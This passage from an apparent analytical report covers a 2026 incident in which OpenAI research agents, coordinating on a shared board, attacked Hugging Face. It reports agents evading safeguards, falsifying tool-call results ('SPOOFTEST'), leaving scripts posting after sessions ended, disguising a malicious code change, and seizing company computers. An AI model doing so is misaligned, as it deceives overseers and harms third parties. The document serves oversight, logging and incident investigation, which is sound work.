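2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that it judged all the misses low-severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

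The replay is encouraging but gives no catch rate, and the model may not have tried the same things the second time. The severity ratings are also open to question. One miss that OpenAI rated low-severity was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

OpenAI published this account on the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Those agents ran in a different environment, without these safeguards. Safely restoring one use of a model is weak evidence that the company runs similar models safely elsewhere.

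In the notebook group, a sequence of actions can begin in one agent's run and end in another's. The monitor therefore needs the notebook as well as the transcripts, because the transcripts alone show twelve short, ordinary sessions. It must also be able to block new wake-ups, since pausing one session leaves the other eleven agents running.

### Official guidance in 2026

Cybersecurity agencies recommend using agents for a narrower range of tasks than many companies now sell them for. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. By this standard, the group of agents that summarises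 papers might be acceptable, but the one that maintains the customer database would not be.

The agencies want a person to approve each action where a mistake could do serious harm. Their examples, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, include resetting systems and deleting critical records. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

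June guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets government bodies use either a person in the loop, who approves actions, or a person on the loop, who watches and can step in. It also calls for real-time monitoring, human review at key stages, and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. A group of agents that runs overnight with nobody watching would meet neither model unless someone received its alerts and could stop it.

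### Oversight and logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on oversight and logging that apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Whether a group of agents is in this class depends on its use, not on whether it runs on a timer or shares a memory. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. A group that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that summarises research papers for general reading probably would not.

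Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. But approving 97% of requests without reading them would be hard to describe as effective oversight.

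Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Other articles require the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

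These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

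## Reconstructing events from many transcripts

An owner can keep every log that the EU's rules require and still be unable to explain what a group of agents did. Each transcript covers one agent, so the history of their joint activity is spread across many agents' transcripts and the shared record.

Reading the transcripts one by one isn't enough to reconstruct this history, partly because agents influence one another through the shared record. A transcript may show that an agent read an entry and acted on it, but the reason for the entry is in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Some actions don't appear in any transcript. For example, some of OpenAI's agents left scripts running that posted to the message board automatically, and Wijk and colleagues found a message from one such script dated about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

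Runs also overlap in time, so it is easy to mistake coincidence for influence. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder on the board as its private mailbox and announced it to the others. About five hours later, another agent created an inbox of its own. Its reasoning shows that it thought it was introducing a new convention, but anyone who had only the board would conclude that it had copied the idea. The earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found came about eight hours after the second inbox.

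Parts of the history can disappear from an agent's session. A program may replace old turns with a summary, and in July some of the agents' working environments reset to an earlier state. The resets wiped recent activity from both the transcripts and the agents' session contexts, but the agents' messages stayed on the board. One agent expressed confusion at finding messages it had sent that were no longer in its context.

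Finally, an entry may mean little to someone who hasn't read what its writer had read. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas because a bug had "no consumer". The agent meant that the program it was attacking threw away the bug's output, so the bug could not reveal the secret text. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. The investigators had more trouble. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, was a stage of a group project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the main coordinator.

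### Three visits and 1,300 transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt made three two-day visits to OpenAI between 30 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. OpenAI provided model time free, and they used roughly $400,000 worth, or about $300 per transcript.

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full. Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, it would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

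The board had 1.2 million entries, but more than a million of them were fragments of about 5,900 files, which agents had cut up to fit into folder names. Only around 63,000 were individual messages.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and they could find the writers of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

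OpenAI responded by providing 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple text search for the board's location. The investigators already had some of them. They learned only from this larger set that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Without the check on 100 messages, they might have published their report before learning this.

### Tracing messages to writers and readers

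The investigators' basic method was to match each message with the agents that wrote and read it:

1. Take a message from the board.
2. Search the transcripts for the action that wrote it.
3. Read what the writer had seen and reasoned beforehand.
4. Find the agents that read the message, and see what each did next.

To cover more of the board, they also started from the transcripts. They had a model read each transcript in stretches short enough to fit in its context, and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read in each stretch. Matching these produced a database of about 110,000 messages with their surrounding context. That count is too high, mainly because it seems to include messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

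The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did. The investigators squared the scores, so that a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1, and found that influence was highly concentrated. If the same is true of the notebook with 1,152 new entries a day, its owner could learn a great deal by finding the few entries that changed what agents did, which may not be the ones read most often.

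Starting from the transcripts cannot reveal that a transcript is missing, but starting from the board can. For their final completeness check, the investigators therefore drew another 100 messages, all from 7 to 13 July, and searched the larger set for their writers. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable or certain writer of six more. One message had no identifiable writer. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its small categories is apparently off by one.)

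Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimate that they have slightly over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts are missing a piece. Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

These figures cover only the main board. An agent that communicated only through other channels, such as Hugging Face data sets, would have left no messages on the board to sample, and the text search would not have selected its transcript.

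### Missing times and missing endings

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run, but no time for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the times within the limits of time and computing power. The investigators built a substitute from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example after asking the computer for the date. If an agent saw time t_a at step a and time t_b at step b, they estimated the time of a step k in between as

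t_k = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (k − a)/(b − a)

An agent that saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100 would have reached step 60 at about 10:10. The estimate goes wrong if a single step, such as a long scan, took most of the half hour.

The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by around nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy in stretches with few of them.

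The results also agree well with OpenAI's timeline. The investigators say the agent discovered working Hugging Face logins at about 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI says 9:41. For the first code run on a Hugging Face server the next day, the investigators give a time of around 16:00 and OpenAI gives 16:07. This is not fully independent confirmation, since the investigators took some technical details from OpenAI. The two accounts also differ on how many working logins the agent found on 10 July. The investigators say two, and OpenAI says 14.

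Even the start date depends on which record one uses. OpenAI's narrative starts with the stray file of 8 May, but its list of key events includes agents writing a file to the package store on 20 April, 18 days earlier.

Some transcripts also stop while the agent was apparently still working, and the investigators never learned why so many agents stopped together on 12 July. They estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. They saw only one transcript from before the 6 July clean-up, and in that transcript agents were already using an earlier board.

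The copy of the board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them change or delete messages. The investigators found failed attempts to do this before 14 July and think successful changes were unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

### Altered transcripts

The 96 transcripts known to contain falsified tool calls make up about 7% of the set. Agents interfered with the software that ran their commands, so that a command could return a false result or be replaced by a different command. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the result came back immediately and read "SPOOFTEST".

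The preparations for such a test appeared in the transcript, so a careful reader could find them. The model that searched for falsified calls missed several, including one by the founder of the message board, so the true share is probably above 7%. The investigators found no case of an agent rewriting an earlier part of its transcript. Agents did edit log files in their own environments, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate system produced.

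OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This does not necessarily contradict the 7%, because OpenAI's claim covers only those logs, while the investigators counted transcripts in which a recorded command or result was false.

Both claims could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. They could also be true if OpenAI means only that no agent erased or rewrote a log, since an unaltered log can still contain a false result. OpenAI does not explain which it means. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

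Neither claim rules out undetected tampering. Wijk and colleagues argue that large-scale undetected tampering is unlikely, because they would expect to find some attempts that were more skilled than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery. The argument is reasonable but weaker for alterations that the model doing the search was bad at spotting.

An owner should therefore treat a transcript as evidence of what the agent received, and check important actions against a record kept by the system at the other end, such as the mail server's log for an email. Records from two sides also helped identify the attackers in July. OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

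### Using AI to read the transcripts

The investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing many others. These analysis agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but often had to rely on the analysis agents' conclusions.

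The investigators found errors in the analysis and expect that others remain. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A model that sorted messages by topic distinguished log tampering from tricking the scoring program so poorly that the investigators merged the two categories.

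The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summarised how the July agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the July agent had approval from the message board and might have believed that the code's owner approved too. But the approval on the board came from other agents, which had no right to approve anything.

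Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out over a thousand transcripts, a bias like this one makes the whole group look better than it was. Checking with a second copy of the same model won't remove the bias, as the malicious change shows.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the agents in the attack, about 5% of which ran on the same model. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading transcripts full of secret cooperation might make the model more likely to cooperate with the agents it was studying. Using a model from another company would reduce this worry, though similar training could give it similar blind spots.

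The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. An owner in the same position can at least estimate how much the analysis misses, for example by hiding 20 known cases of falsified or harmful activity among the transcripts and counting how many the model reports. If it finds 18, its detection rate for such cases is probably between 68% and 99%. Ordinary code can also check that every quotation in a summary appears in the transcript, which catches invented quotations but not a misleading selection of real ones.

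### The log an owner needs

Most of these difficulties arose because nobody had recorded the relevant information at the time. Each gap suggests something the owner of the 12 agents should log from the first day.

| What to record | The gap in the July records |
|---|---|
| What started each wake-up and what ended it | Nobody could explain why many agents stopped together |
| Every entry read, and which version | The investigators had to work out from transcripts who had read what |
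| Every entry written, and the run that wrote it | Agents chose their own names and could post under one another's |
| Every action, with a matching record from the system that received it | Some recorded commands and results were false |
| The session context before each summary or reset | Some activity was lost |
| The time of every event, from one clock | The investigators had to estimate times |

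The program that runs the agents should write this log, because agents can misidentify themselves. On 13 July, an agent on the message board reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. The agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature. If the program stamps each entry with the run that wrote it, agents don't have to prove their identity to one another. The program should also stamp messages from background scripts, which can keep posting after the run has ended.

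A common clock matters even in a small group. If agents wake every two and a half minutes and one computer's clock is three minutes slow, a reply written on that computer could appear older than the entry it answers. The simplest remedy is for the notebook's software to number entries and readings in the order they happen.

The log should be on a separate computer that accepts new records but doesn't allow anyone using the agents' logins to change or delete old ones. The agents shouldn't be able to read it either, or it becomes another shared record. To detect changes, the program can calculate a short fingerprint h_n for each record r_n from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

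h_n = H(h_{n−1}, r_n)

H is a standard function for which nobody can practically find two inputs with the same output. Changing an old record changes every later fingerprint, so the owner only needs to copy the latest fingerprint somewhere else, for example once a day, to detect later tampering. This doesn't detect a record that was false when the program wrote it.

Such a log takes up little space. The group's 12,672 readings a day, at 100 bytes each, come to about 1.3 megabytes, or less than half a gigabyte a year. Full transcripts of 5,000 tokens per wake-up would add roughly four gigabytes a year. Privacy is a greater concern than storage, because the log contains a copy of every client detail that an agent has read. The owner needs to limit who can open the log and how long it is kept.

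The owner can also run the investigators' completeness check as a routine test each month by picking 20 notebook entries at random and tracing each one to the run that wrote it and to the entry's source. If all 20 traces succeed, up to 14% of entries could still be untraceable. If 100 out of 100 succeed, the limit falls to 3%.

### One false entry, with and without the log

Suppose the owner of the 12 agents doesn't yet know about the false claim that the A7 pump is no longer on sale, and has only seen an invoice for six B2 pumps that nobody needed.

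Without the log, the owner opens the transcript of the agent that placed the order at 14:00 on Tuesday. The agent had followed a procedure in the notebook to use the B2 in small systems, which was recorded without a reason or an author. The group wrote about 1,392 entries between the false claim at 09:00 on Monday and the order. Reading them at a minute each would take 23 hours, and the owner doesn't know how far back to go. If the owner does find the agent that wrote the procedure, it will look like the source of the error, although it had only relied on a summary.

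With the log, the owner can follow the order back one run at a time.

| Run | What started it | What it had read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 9, Tuesday 14:00 | Timer | The procedure, version 1 | Ordered six B2 pumps |
| Agent 5, Tuesday 10:30 | Timer | Monday's summary, version 1 | Wrote the procedure |
| Agent 1, Monday 23:00 | Nightly job | The claim about the A7, version 1 | Wrote the summary |
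| Agent 3, Monday 09:00 | Timer | A reseller's web page | Wrote the claim |

The table leaves out everything else these runs read. Agent 9 had also loaded 22 new entries, so the log narrows the candidates from about 1,400 to 23. To find the one that mattered, the owner can read the agent's reasoning or repeat the run without one of the entries.

The nightly summary is the hardest step to trace because the run that wrote it had read about 1,100 entries. The owner can search these entries for "A7" because the summary names the pump. The search would have failed if the summary had included only that some older pumps were unavailable. The program should therefore require each line of a summary to cite the entries it came from.

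The version numbers matter if somebody has edited the claim. Suppose agent 3 corrected it at noon on Wednesday. An owner who looked at the notebook on Thursday would find a true statement and might rule it out as the cause. The version number in the log would show that the agent that emailed the client had read the earlier, false version.

The owner can then search the log in the other direction to list every run that read the claim. This list includes the run that emailed the client, even though the email played no part in the order. The owner can also use the list to find other work to check before withdrawing the claim and anything derived from it.

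### Who should investigate

METR has argued that AI companies should track such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which METR published before its own investigation. A full inquiry would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would also look for causes in training and assess whether the company's planned remedies address them.

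METR's main reason is that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. METR's May 2026 report had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A company that investigates only its own incidents may treat each one as an exception, and it has an interest in finding a cause that is easy to fix.

METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was one of these shorter inquiries.

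| Access that METR wants | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | Transcripts with slightly over 90% of the main board's activity in one week |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
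| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Training experiments that leave out part of the data | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI set the dates, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in a private version. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms and to say whether the removals mattered. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

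They took no payment apart from the free model use. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and removals, but they stand by their conclusions.

Critics reply that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated can edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They also object that the scope excluded the agents' earlier and later activity, including the days when agents took control of OpenAI's own computers. Some want investigators to have a legal right of access, as the US agency that investigates transport accidents does.

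The objection to the scope seems the stronger of the two. The published report contains much that is awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts. OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without broader data, which it said would take much longer to collect, but it provided a nearly complete set of transcripts for the third visit. But even good data on one week cannot show whether the same things happened in other weeks.

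A small firm has a similar conflict of interest when the person who set up the agents also investigates their failures. Someone else should be able to open the log without that person's permission, choose which entries to trace, and report the results unedited.
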